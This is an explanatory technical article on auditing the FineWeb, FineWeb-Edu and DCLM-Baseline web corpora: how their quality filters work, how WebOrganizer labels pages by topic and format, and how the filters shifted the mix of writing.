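# Auditing filtered web corpora by topic, format and genre

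## What are FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and what does an audit ask of them?

Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text, most of which now comes from crawls of the public web. A raw crawl is full of menus, advertising, spam and repetition, so the people who build training corpora discard most of it. In recent years, many of them have made the last cut with a quality filter, which uses a model to score every document and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This changes what kinds of writing a language model learns from. An audit estimates what kinds of text a corpus contains and how filtering changed the mix.

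Such audits usually examine FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, three English corpora released in 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built the first two. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large group from universities and companies built DCLM-Baseline. Anyone can download all three and count what is in them. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading models because the developers do not publish their training sets.

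### From crawl to pool

All three corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. The archive stores each page as HTML, so the first step is to extract the main text from the navigation bars and cookie notices around it. Common Crawl also supplies extracted text files, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in them. They ran the extraction library trafilatura on the HTML instead, and a model trained on the result scored better on benchmarks than one trained on the supplied text.

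The next step is to apply cleaning rules, which are crude mechanical tests. FineWeb's builders removed adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and repetitive or malformed pages. This left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024.

Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates using MinHash, a method for spotting near-identical documents without comparing them in full. It reduces each document to 112 numbers computed from its runs of five consecutive words, splits the numbers into 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group. Two documents whose five-word runs overlap by a fraction s match with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% at s = 0.75 and 98.8% at s = 0.85. They deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.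 Further rules, several of which target pages with many very short or repeated lines, reduced FineWeb to its final 15 trillion.

The pool is the cleaned and deduplicated text to which someone applies a quality filter. FineWeb is the pool for FineWeb-Edu. Despite its name, DCLM-Pool is 240 trillion tokens of raw extracted text, which Li and colleagues had to clean and deduplicate before they filtered it.

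### The two quality filters

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from one 2024 snapshot for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that abstracts of research papers would not dominate the top scores. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have been far too expensive, so they trained a small model on 410,000 of the ratings. It applies a linear regression to the list of numbers that a frozen embedding model produces for each page. They round the result to the nearest whole number and keep pages that score at least 3, so the effective threshold is a raw score of about 2.5.

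The keep-or-drop decision reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82% on the 50,000 rated pages held back for validation. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, and a schoolteacher might judge some pages differently. The pages kept from FineWeb contain 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of its total.

The DCLM filter scores web pages by how closely they resemble a reference set. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a very fast classifier that uses a page's single words and adjacent word pairs, on 400,000 examples, half positive and half negative. The negatives were random web pages. Of the positives, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers made for training assistants. The other 100,000 or so came from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations, and each joins a question to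 its top-voted answer. A page's score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the positive label. DCLM-Baseline consists of the top 10% of documents by that score, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe this reference set as "consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations". That looks wrong by number of examples, since about half are forum posts, though the balance by length could differ. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the set more accurately as instruction-style and question-and-answer text on many subjects, with no encyclopedia or book prose. An auditor who reads "GPT-4 conversations" will expect the filter to pick out text that sounds like a chatbot, even though about half of its positive examples are explanations that Reddit users wrote for each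 other.

Both teams used benchmark scores to choose their filter settings. Li and colleagues tried Wikipedia, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit, and a mixture that included books as alternative positive examples. They kept the instruction-and-Reddit set because a model trained on its selections scored 41.0 on their main group of tasks, against 37.5 for the best alternative. They chose to keep the top-scoring 10% of documents for the same reason (15% gave 39.8 and 20% gave 38.7). Penedo and colleagues chose a minimum score of 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks against results on other tests, such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Neither team set a target for how much fiction, news or argument to keep, so any change in the amount of those kinds of writing is a by-product of the filtering.

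One of the two cuts uses a fixed minimum score, so the fraction of documents it keeps can vary between snapshots. The other keeps the top 10% of documents, which fixes that fraction in advance but not the number of tokens.

### Which comparisons isolate a filter

FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of FineWeb. The filter ran after extraction, cleaning and deduplication, so any difference in content between the two corpora comes from the filter, provided that the comparison covers the same snapshots (Hugging Face planned to keep adding new ones). In a small audit of this kind, Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 documents from each corpus, grouped them by similarity of content into 100 dense clusters, and had a language model name the clusters. Education and history made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while the shares of business and law, entertainment, and travel and property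 were smaller.

DCLM-Baseline is not a subset of FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu, and the table shows how much differs besides the filter. The FineWeb and DCLM teams both borrowed cleaning rules from two older corpora, RefinedWeb and C4.

| Step | FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crawls | 96 snapshots, 2013–2024 | Common Crawl, 2013–2022 |
| Text extraction | trafilatura | resiliparse |
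| Cleaning rules | part of RefinedWeb's, most of C4's, three new ones | RefinedWeb's |
| Deduplication | whole documents, within each snapshot | paragraphs and documents, within large shards of the corpus |

Differences between corpora that come from any of these rows are pipeline effects. Some are small. Resiliparse retains about 10% more text per page than trafilatura, including dates and section titles that leave formatting traces in DCLM-Baseline. Others directly affect what an audit counts. FineWeb's builders adopted a C4 rule that drops any page containing a curly bracket, a character common in program code, and they warn that code is probably scarce in the result. FineWeb can also contain the same page many times, once for each snapshot that captured it, so long-lived pages count more in its totals.

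Deduplication alone can change a corpus about as much as a quality filter does. At one stage, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots, working back from the newest. This left only 10% of the text in a 2013 snapshot, about 31 billion tokens. They compared it with a deduplicated version of the text they had removed. The text they had kept contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, and a model trained on it scored lower.

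Crawl dates matter most for recent topics. Li and colleagues used no crawls after 2022, to keep out text written by language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so DCLM-Baseline can contain almost nothing that people wrote about it, however the filter would have scored that writing. If an auditor found more writing about chatbots in FineWeb than in DCLM-Baseline, the difference would mainly be due to crawl dates.

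Direct comparisons of the released corpora are common nonetheless. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a small language model of that name, compares a model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on tests of school and academic knowledge, and the DCLM model did better on two tests of common sense. The developers explain this by saying that FineWeb-Edu is educational while DCLM-Baseline has more varied, conversational text. That may well describe the corpora correctly, but the experiment cannot show that the filters gave them these qualities, because the corpora differ in every row of the table as well as in the filter.

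To isolate the effect of the filters, Wettig and colleagues, whose WebOrganizer scheme labels pages by topic and by format, ran both filters over the same 200 billion tokens and kept the highest-scoring 29 billion from each. Any difference between the two selections therefore comes from the filters. The selections differ somewhat from the released corpora, however. Each keeps 14.5% of the pool, a looser cut than the 9% of tokens kept in FineWeb-Edu. The pool also came from the DCLM project's raw text, so the FineWeb-Edu filter scored pages prepared differently from the rated pages it was trained on.

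An audit can therefore examine either a filter or a training set, and the two need different data. Auditors can measure what a filter does by comparing its output with the pool it was applied to. They have to label DCLM-Baseline itself to describe what a model trained on it was exposed to, including the effects of the rest of the pipeline.

### Share, amplification and retention rate

Audits report their results in a few simple quantities. A category's share is the percentage of a corpus that falls in it, counted in tokens unless documents are named. Amplification is the category's share after filtering divided by its share in the pool. The retention rate is the fraction of the category's text that survives. Take an invented pool of 1,000 million tokens with three kinds of page, and a filter that keeps 100 million:

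| | Pool (millions) | Kept (millions) | Share before | Share after | Amplification | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 100 | 30 | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 30% |
| News | 500 | 60 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Product pages | 400 | 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 2.5% |

A category's amplification is its retention rate divided by the overall retention rate. Here, the filter kept 30% of tutorial text and 10% of all text, so tutorials have an amplification of 3. Amplification above 1 means only that a category shrank less than the pool as a whole. The filter amplified news, for example, even though it removed 88% of the news text.

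The maximum possible amplification therefore depends on how strict the filter is. The experiment by Wettig and colleagues kept 14.5% of the pool, so even a category that was kept in full could reach only 6.9. FineWeb-Edu keeps 9%, which puts the limit at about 11.5. Amplifications are not directly comparable between filters that keep different fractions of the pool, and a stricter setting will tend to produce more extreme values from the same scoring model.

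Penedo and colleagues instead reported the difference between each cluster's two shares. By this measure, the invented news category gains 10 points and looks important. A category that went from 0.1% to 0.3% would gain only 0.2 points and be invisible on the chart, although its amplification is 3.0, the same as that of tutorials. For rare kinds of text, the ratio is more informative than the difference but harder to estimate, because it rests on few documents.

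None of these quantities describes within-category selection, meaning which documents a filter keeps among those with the same label. The 30 million tokens of surviving tutorials could be a fair cross-section or consist entirely of algebra lessons, and every figure in the table would be the same.

Alignment-relevant content is text thought likely to influence how a model behaves as an assistant, such as discussion of AI behaviour, fiction with AI characters, and moral argument. AI discourse is the part that describes AI systems and how they behave, in fact or fiction, and researchers have begun to test its effect on models. There is no agreed list of what counts as alignment-relevant content, and none of the three corpora has a label for it, so anyone who wants to measure its share must first decide what to include.

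## How does WebOrganizer give each page a topic and a format?

Measuring each category's share of a corpus requires a label on every page, and Common Crawl supplies none. There are far too many websites to use a page's source site as a ready-made label. Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each in their 200-billion-token pool, and another 14.7 million with fewer. They wanted a short list of recognisable categories, each common enough to matter, so that readers could see a corpus's make-up at a glance.

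WebOrganizer has two lists of categories, one for topics and one for formats. A page's topic is what it is about, and its format is its style, purpose and origin. The WebOrganizer paper, for example, has the topic Science & Technology and the format Academic Writing.

### Drafting the categories

Wettig and colleagues first drafted broad categories based on the volunteer-built web directory Curlie, the categories of Google's AdSense advertising service, Wikipedia's ontology and a list of the most frequent websites. They then had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, sort samples of Common Crawl pages, reviewed its choices, and revised the definitions over several rounds.

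They merged subjects that were too rare to stand alone. Mining, agriculture, manufacturing and utilities became Industrial, mathematics went into Science & Technology, and cooking recipes went into Tutorial. They also merged categories that the model struggled to tell apart. It was often unsure whether a page was a comment section or a discussion forum, for instance, so the two became one format. The final scheme therefore depends partly on what a language model can work out from a page's address and plain text, without seeing the layout. It has 24 topics and 24 formats:

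| | Categories |
|---|---|
| Topics | Adult; Art & Design; Crime & Law; Education & Jobs; Entertainment; Fashion & Beauty; Finance & Business; Food & Dining; Games; Hardware; Health; History; Home & Hobbies; Industrial; Literature; Politics; Religion; Science & Technology; Social Life; Software; Software Development; Sports & Fitness; Transportation; Travel |
| Formats | About (Organization); About (Personal); Academic Writing; Audio Transcript; Comment Section; Content Listing; Creative Writing; Customer Support; Documentation; FAQ; Knowledge Article; Legal Notices; Listicle; News (Organization); News Article; Nonfiction Writing; Personal Blog; Product Page; Q&A Forum; Spam / Ads; Structured Data; Truncated; Tutorial; User Review |

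### From the prompt to a label on every page

The large model labels each page using its address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, and the 24 definitions, lettered A to X. Language models tend to favour options in certain positions, so Wettig and colleagues shuffled the definitions for each page. This removes the bias on average, though position can still affect individual labels. They also included, in random order, five example pages that could each fit several categories, with explanations of how to choose between them. They instructed the model to pick the most prominent category and avoid shortcuts such as matching words. For example, a page with "/blog/" in its address might be a company announcement.

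The model has to start its answer with the letter of the category it chooses. Since a language model assigns a probability to every next token, Wettig and colleagues could read off the probabilities of the 24 letters and rescale them to add up to 1. A page might come out as 70% Personal Blog and 20% Nonfiction Writing, with the other 10% spread over the remaining formats. The prompt also asks for an explanation, but the model writes it after the letter, so the explanation cannot affect the label.

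As with the FineWeb-Edu filter, a small model trained to imitate the large one does the bulk of the work, a method called distillation. Wettig and colleagues started from gte-base-en-v1.5, an embedding model with 140 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens of a page, and trained it in two stages:

1. They trained it on about 1 million pages labelled by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller and cheaper model.
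2. They continued on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405B model. It had labelled 100,000, but they held back 20,000 for validation and testing.

The classifier learned to match the large model's probabilities, not just its top choice. The usual loss for this is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, summed over the 24 categories, where pₖ is the large model's probability for category k and qₖ is the classifier's. If the large model splits its probability for a page between two formats, training pushes the classifier towards the same split.

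Wettig and colleagues did this once for topic and once for format, then labelled the whole pool with the two classifiers. The stored labels record only the top category, so a page given a 51% probability of Politics counts the same towards that category's share as one given 99%. Getting the full probabilities requires running the classifiers again, and the web page for WebOrganizer's *FormatClassifier* explains how. They have also released the labelled pool, and their project site shows random pages from each category, with a warning that some labels may be wrong.

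The training pages came from the DCLM project's extracted text. FineWeb's text comes from a different extraction tool, and nobody seems to have measured how much this matters when an auditor applies the classifiers to it.

### Boundary rules and three hard pages

The definitions include rules for ambiguous cases. Several of them affect where an auditor should look for fiction, philosophy and debate:

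| Kind of page | Label |
|---|---|
| Philosophy, linguistics, literary criticism | Topic: Literature |
| Stories, novels, poems, song lyrics | Topic: whatever the text is about. Format: Creative Writing |
| Social issues, activism, the making of laws | Topic: Politics |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | Format: Comment Section |
| Threads with an explicit question and answers | Format: Q&A Forum |
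| Essays, editorials and memoirs by professional writers | Format: Nonfiction Writing |
| An individual's experiences and opinions | Format: Personal Blog |
| Interviews, podcasts, speeches | Format: Audio Transcript |

The name Literature is misleading because the topic covers writing about books, language and ideas, while a novel normally goes elsewhere. The prompt by Wettig and colleagues gives the example of a book excerpt about a first date, which belongs under Social Life. None of the topic definitions mentions artificial intelligence, so a page about AI could reasonably go into Science & Technology, which covers the sciences and engineering; Software, which covers the use of programs and the internet; or Software Development, which covers algorithms and coding.

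Three invented pages show what this means in practice. The labels suggested here follow from the written definitions, and the classifiers might choose differently.

A short story in which a ship's computer hides a reactor fault from the crew clearly has the format Creative Writing. Its topic is most likely Science & Technology, but Software is defensible, and so is Social Life if most of the story concerns friendships among the crew. The topic cannot be Literature, because a literary text takes the topic of its contents. Stories about deceptive AI will therefore be spread across several topics, and their format, Creative Writing, also includes love poems and pop lyrics.

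A forum thread about whether advanced AI could escape human control has the format Comment Section if the posts simply follow one another. The same discussion on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is a Q&A Forum. If the page opens with a 3,000-word essay and ends with a few short replies, the format is probably Nonfiction Writing or Personal Blog, because the essay is the most prominent part. In all three cases, the topic is probably Science & Technology. But a thread about regulation fits Politics better, and one about whether machines can have goals of their own could go under Literature, which includes philosophy.

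The last page is a blog post by a philosophy lecturer on whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. Literature applies because the post is moral philosophy, but it is also about medicine, which belongs to Health. Its format could be Personal Blog, since one person is giving an opinion, or Nonfiction Writing, since it is an essay by someone who writes professionally. Its topic would probably be Politics if it were about abortion law, or Religion if it argued from scripture. WebOrganizer has no category for moral argument, and no single topic contains nearly all of it.

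Each page gets one topic and one format, so the shares don't count the second most likely label. The pages that introduce the classifiers give some simpler examples. One contains a question about making a good sandwich and a link to the article. The format classifier labels it Truncated, which fits the rule that a Tutorial must contain the actual instructions. WebOrganizer's *TopicClassifier* labels a page on building a computer from scratch as Hardware, although Home & Hobbies covers do-it-yourself projects.

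### How accurate are the labels?

Wettig and colleagues tested the small classifier on 10,000 validation pages. They measured accuracy as the percentage of pages on which it chose the same category as the 405B model, counting only pages where the 405B model gave its top category a probability of at least 75%. 86% of topic labels and 79% of format labels met this threshold.

| | Topic, average | Topic, worst category | Format, average | Format, worst category |
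|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 93.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 80.5% |
| Without two-stage training | 91.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 74.1% |
| Without the page's address | 92.1% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |

The two-stage training mainly helped the worst format, which gained more than six points. Using the page's address improved format labels more than topic labels. An auditor whose corpus does not record addresses can use a version trained on text alone, which scores about three points lower on format. Wettig and colleagues do not name the worst categories, though it would be useful to know whether Creative Writing is one of them.

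These figures are higher than they would be for a whole corpus because the tests excluded uncertain pages. About one page in seven was excluded from the topic test and one in five from the format test. These were the pages the large model was least certain about, presumably including many like the three above. If the classifiers had disagreed with the large model on every excluded page, overall agreement would be about 80% for topic and 73% for format. The true figures must lie between these minimums and the published ones.

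The large model's own labels also varied slightly when Wettig and colleagues reordered the categories and examples. It chose the same topic for 98% of the confident pages and the same format for 97%. They conclude that the small classifiers add roughly five percentage points of error to the large model's own.

Nobody knows how large that error is, because Wettig and colleagues inspected the model's labels while designing the categories but did not have people label a test set for comparison. The topic classifier's 93.5% accuracy therefore means that it closely imitates Llama-3.1-405B on clear cases. If the large model consistently mislabeled satire as news, a classifier that imitated it perfectly would make the same mistake and score 100%.

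### Topic and format carry different information

Two sets of labels are worth having only if they do not largely repeat each other. To test this, Wettig and colleagues used normalized mutual information, or NMI. The calculation starts from entropy, H, which measures how uncertain someone would be about a page's label before seeing it. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing the format F reduces the uncertainty about the topic T:

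I(T;F) = Σ p(t,f) log [ p(t,f) / (p(t) p(f)) ]

Here p(t,f) is the fraction of pages with topic t and format f. Dividing by the average of the two entropies puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

NMI(T;F) = 2 I(T;F) / (H(T) + H(F))

An NMI of 0 means that topic and format are independent, and an NMI of 1 means that each determines the other. For values in between, suppose a corpus has two equally common topics and two equally common formats. Someone guessing a page's format without knowing the topic would be right half the time. If knowing the topic raised that to 68%, the NMI would be about 0.10, and at 88% it would be about 0.47.

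WebOrganizer's topics and formats have a normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.10. Wettig and colleagues call this close to zero and treat the two as roughly independent. That seems fair overall, though some pairs, such as Documentation and Software Development, occur together much more often than chance would predict. A low NMI doesn't show whether the labels are correct, since random labels would also score about zero.

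The comparison with k-means clustering is more informative for an auditor. This method needs no category definitions. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and k-means groups documents whose numbers are close together. Wettig and colleagues sorted the pool into 24 clusters, using the embedding model behind their classifiers but without the extra training. The clusters had an NMI of about 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format. With 576 clusters, the number of possible topic and format pairs, these values changed by at most 0.03.

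So clustering mostly groups pages by subject, and finer clusters do not help. The text does contain clues to format, since the same embedding model reached 91.8% on format once it had labelled examples to learn from. Without labels, differences of subject seem to outweigh these clues. This limits the small audit in which Penedo and colleagues grouped FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu pages into 100 clusters. Their clustering setup was different, but a filter that replaced health forum threads with health articles would probably still have changed their chart very little.

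### Finer schemes

Wettig and colleagues suggested improving their scheme by adding a hierarchy, which would split Science & Technology into its disciplines, and by allowing multiple labels for pages that fit more than one category. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) adopted both ideas in *Essential-Web v1.0*, a corpus of 24 trillion tokens from the company Essential AI. Each of its 23.6 billion documents has labels in 12 categories and can have a second label in each.

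Hojel and colleagues labelled subject matter with numeric codes modelled on the Dewey library system. The first digit gives a broad field (5 is science), and the second and third narrow it (51 is mathematics, 512 is algebra). Philosophy and psychology have their own first digit, separate from literature, so the lecturer's blog post would no longer share a label with book criticism. The thread on AI risk could have computer science as its first label and philosophy as its second. For page type, they used both WebOrganizer's formats and a list of their own. They also added properties that WebOrganizer does not record, including the education level a reader needs, the depth of reasoning and the technical correctness of the content.

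The method is again distillation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, labelled about 100 million pages, and a model with half a billion parameters was trained to reproduce its labels. Hojel and colleagues then compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random pages. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Two annotators counted as agreeing on a page if they shared at least one label, and Pₑ accounts for this.

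| Label | κ, small model against GPT-4o and Claude |
|---|---|
| Subject, first digit | 0.88 |
| Subject, two digits | 0.81 |
| Subject, three digits | 0.63 |
| WebOrganizer's formats | 0.88 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.72 |
| Extraction errors in the text | 0.27 |

Agreement falls as the subject codes get finer, so more detailed labels are also noisier. Hojel and colleagues point out that kappa can exaggerate differences when most pages share one label. For extraction errors, kappa was 0.27 although raw agreement was 79%.

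Detailed categories are most clearly useful for rare subjects. Hojel and colleagues picked 42 websites or sections of websites devoted to mathematics. The small model gave the mathematics code to 97.6% of their pages, but to only 0.52% of all pages. WebOrganizer cannot select mathematics pages because it groups them with other pages under Science & Technology. Dedicated mathematics sites are an easy test, though, and the model may well miss a proof in the middle of a forum thread.

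Hojel and colleagues also compared language models with people, which Wettig and colleagues did not do. Six people labelled 1,150 documents between them for subject, WebOrganizer format, reasoning depth and education level. Averaged over these four labels, κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3). Between the two language models it was 0.81. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people, which Hojel and colleagues take as a reason to use models as the reference.

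If people agree only moderately, the categories may be too vague to have one right answer, and language models may agree with each other because they learned similar patterns from similar text. The averages also combine format with reasoning depth, which is much more subjective, so they do not measure human agreement on WebOrganizer's formats alone. Still, they suggest that auditors should be wary of calling any of these labels correct just because several models assigned it.

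Later annotation models label more properties of each page. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, uses a model called propella-1-4b to describe each document by 18 properties, such as its business sector, audience level and any commercial bias. One property is a one-sentence description in free text. This may be the most useful one for rare subjects, since an auditor could search the descriptions for stories about deceptive AI, for example, without a predefined category.

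## What do topic and format shares show about the two filters?

Once every page had a topic and a format label, Wettig and colleagues counted what each quality filter kept. For each filter, they took the highest-scoring documents from their 200-billion-token pool until they had about 30 billion tokens, slightly more than the 29 billion they needed for a training run. They then added up the tokens under each label.

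Each selection contains about 15% of the pool, and neither is a released corpus. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline use tighter cuts, which probably push the shares of most categories further in the same direction.

### What each filter amplified

The table covers 18 of the 48 categories.

| Category | Share of pool | Amplification, FineWeb-Edu filter | Amplification, DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | |
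| History | 2.3% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Literature | 4.9% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Politics | 7.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Formats** | | | |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
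| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter mainly increased the share of reference and scholarly writing on school subjects. Science & Technology was the eleventh-largest topic in the pool but is the largest in this selection, at 15.8%. Knowledge articles rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of the text. Writing about schools and courses gained much less, because WebOrganizer puts a lesson on volcanoes under science and reserves Education & Jobs for pages about teaching, training and careers. Religion rose slightly more than Education & Jobs (1.7 against 1.6), even though the filter's prompt was about grade-school knowledge.

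The DCLM filter changed the topic shares less than the FineWeb-Edu filter did. The formats it amplified most are those in which people answer questions, talk or tell stories. Personal blogs, comment sections, creative writing and audio transcripts make up 36% of the pool, 49% of the DCLM filter's selection and 24% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's. The concern that quality filters strip out fiction and conversation therefore applies to the FineWeb-Edu filter but not to the DCLM filter. For the same number of tokens, the DCLM filter's selection contains about four times as much creative writing as the FineWeb-Edu filter's.

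Both filters amplified knowledge articles, academic writing, tutorials, essays, technical documentation and question-and-answer pages. Both suppressed shop pages, spam, lists of links, news and company announcements, though the DCLM filter often did so more strongly. It cut lists of links and company announcements each to about 0.2 of their pool share, compared with 0.7 and 0.8 under the FineWeb-Edu filter.

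The DCLM filter favors Q&A forums because all its positive training examples pair a question or an instruction with an answer. Its preference for creative writing is harder to explain. The filter uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, so it may be responding to the ordinary running prose that stories share with Reddit explanations and that shop listings lack. Testing this guess would require looking at which words raise a story's score.

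Benchmark performance does not seem to explain it either. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of topics and another 512 on random mixtures of formats. They fitted a regression to predict a model's benchmark loss from its training mixture, then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the best mixture had 6.4 times the pool's share of Science & Technology and 6.2 times its share of Academic Writing, both close to the 6.5 limit they had set. Creative Writing fell to a fifth of its pool share. The FineWeb-Edu filter moved these three categories in the same directions. For HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, the best mixture had 5.7 times the pool's share of tutorials and half its share of creative writing. These predictions rest on very small models and are noisy, as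 Wettig and colleagues warn, but more fiction does not appear to help on either benchmark.

### How far each filter moved the mix

Total variation distance sums up a shift across all categories in one number. If a category k has share pₖ in the pool and qₖ in the selection, then

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

The sum counts each point of share that moves twice, once where it is lost and once where it is gained, so the formula divides the sum by two. The result is the percentage of the text that would need a different label to turn one mix into the other. In the first section's invented pool of tutorials, news and product pages, the shares changed by 20, 10 and 30 points, so the distance is half of 60, or 30 points.

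Applying the formula to the published shares for all 24 topics and all 24 formats gives these distances, which rounding in the shares could change by about a point:

| | Topics | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Pool to FineWeb-Edu filter's selection | 36 | 31 |
| Pool to DCLM filter's selection | 20 | 28 |
| Between the two selections | 31 | 30 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter moved the topic mix almost twice as far as the DCLM filter. Science & Technology, Health and History account for nearly three-quarters of the share that topics gained. The two filters moved the format mix by similar amounts but in different ways. The DCLM filter shifted 28 percentage points, mostly away from product pages, lists of links and news articles, and spread the gains over 11 formats. The FineWeb-Edu filter increased the share of only eight formats, and most of the gain went to knowledge articles, essays and academic writing.

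The last row shows that the two selections differ in format about as much from each other as either does from the pool. A reader who knows that a developer used a "quality filter" can therefore infer little about the resulting mix of writing unless the developer also names the filter.

The distance also depends on how finely the categories are divided. Splitting a category can only increase the distance or leave it unchanged, because gains and losses that cancelled out within the category may now count separately. If the FineWeb-Edu filter kept more physics and less engineering, the 36 points would not include that shift. Large categories also dominate the total. Creative Writing nearly tripled under the DCLM filter, but its gain of 3.5 points adds less than two points to the distance after halving.

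### Do audits of the released corpora agree?

Three other audits examined the released corpora. One grouped documents by clustering. The other two took their labels from language models, as WebOrganizer does, so they could share some of its errors, but they used different models and category lists.

The closest match is the cluster audit of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by Penedo and colleagues, because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of FineWeb. Their clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups documents in dense regions and leaves isolated ones unclustered.

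Their clusters moved in the same directions as the WebOrganizer topics. "Business, Finance, Law" shrank, as did Finance & Business (0.5) and Crime & Law (0.7) under the FineWeb-Edu filter. "Entertainment, Film, Theater" shrank too, and so did "Places, Travel, Real Estate", which WebOrganizer splits between Travel (0.4) and Home & Hobbies (0.5). The filter strongly favoured a cluster called "History, Culture, Politics". WebOrganizer separates history from politics, and its figures suggest that most of the gain was history (4.0) and very little was politics (1.1). Someone who saw only the cluster result might wrongly conclude that educational filtering greatly increases political writing.

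Penedo and colleagues also compared the two corpora without using categories. They trained models on each corpus and measured their perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, on writing from many sources. The FineWeb model generally did better on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, as well as on broad web text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. These results fit the filter's amplifications for comment sections (0.5), knowledge articles (4.2), academic writing (3.6) and documentation (2.7). Perplexity is indirect evidence about a corpus's content, but it is not affected by a label classifier's errors.

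The second audit, from *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024), covers seven web corpora, including FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort random samples into 13 categories or "Other". FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline contained much less advertising than FineWeb, which agrees with the low amplifications for product pages and spam. FineWeb-Edu also had many texts under Science and Education. Corpora with similar cleaning and filtering had similar mixes of categories. For instance, FineWeb resembled C4 and RefinedWeb, whose builders also relied on mechanical rules and deduplication.

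In the most recent comparison, *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a competing corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan and argue that filters such as these two leave a corpus too narrow. They labelled 50 million documents from each of several corpora with 26 broad categories and 105 finer ones, using a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o's labels on 500,000 documents. The three largest categories held 48.2% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, against 26.5% in CuraWeb.

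They also measured entropy, which is highest when text is spread evenly over the categories. The formula is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits. An entropy of 3.73 bits, for example, corresponds to an even spread over about 13 categories, and 4.31 bits to about 20. The same calculation on the WebOrganizer topic shares gives the first column of this table:

| | 24 WebOrganizer topics | 26 CuraWeb categories | 105 CuraWeb categories |
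|---|---|---|---|
| Before quality filtering | 4.41 (pool) | 4.44 (Common Crawl) | 5.92 (Common Crawl) |
| DCLM | 4.24 (selection) | 4.31 (released corpus) | 6.12 (released corpus) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.94 (selection) | 3.73 (released corpus) | 5.48 (released corpus) |

Under both sets of broad categories, FineWeb-Edu is clearly narrower than unfiltered text, and DCLM is only slightly narrower. FineWeb-Edu also has less varied wording than DCLM. In samples of 50 million documents with similar amounts of text, Li, Zhou and colleagues found 3.2 million distinct word sequences in FineWeb-Edu and 4.7 million in DCLM-Baseline.

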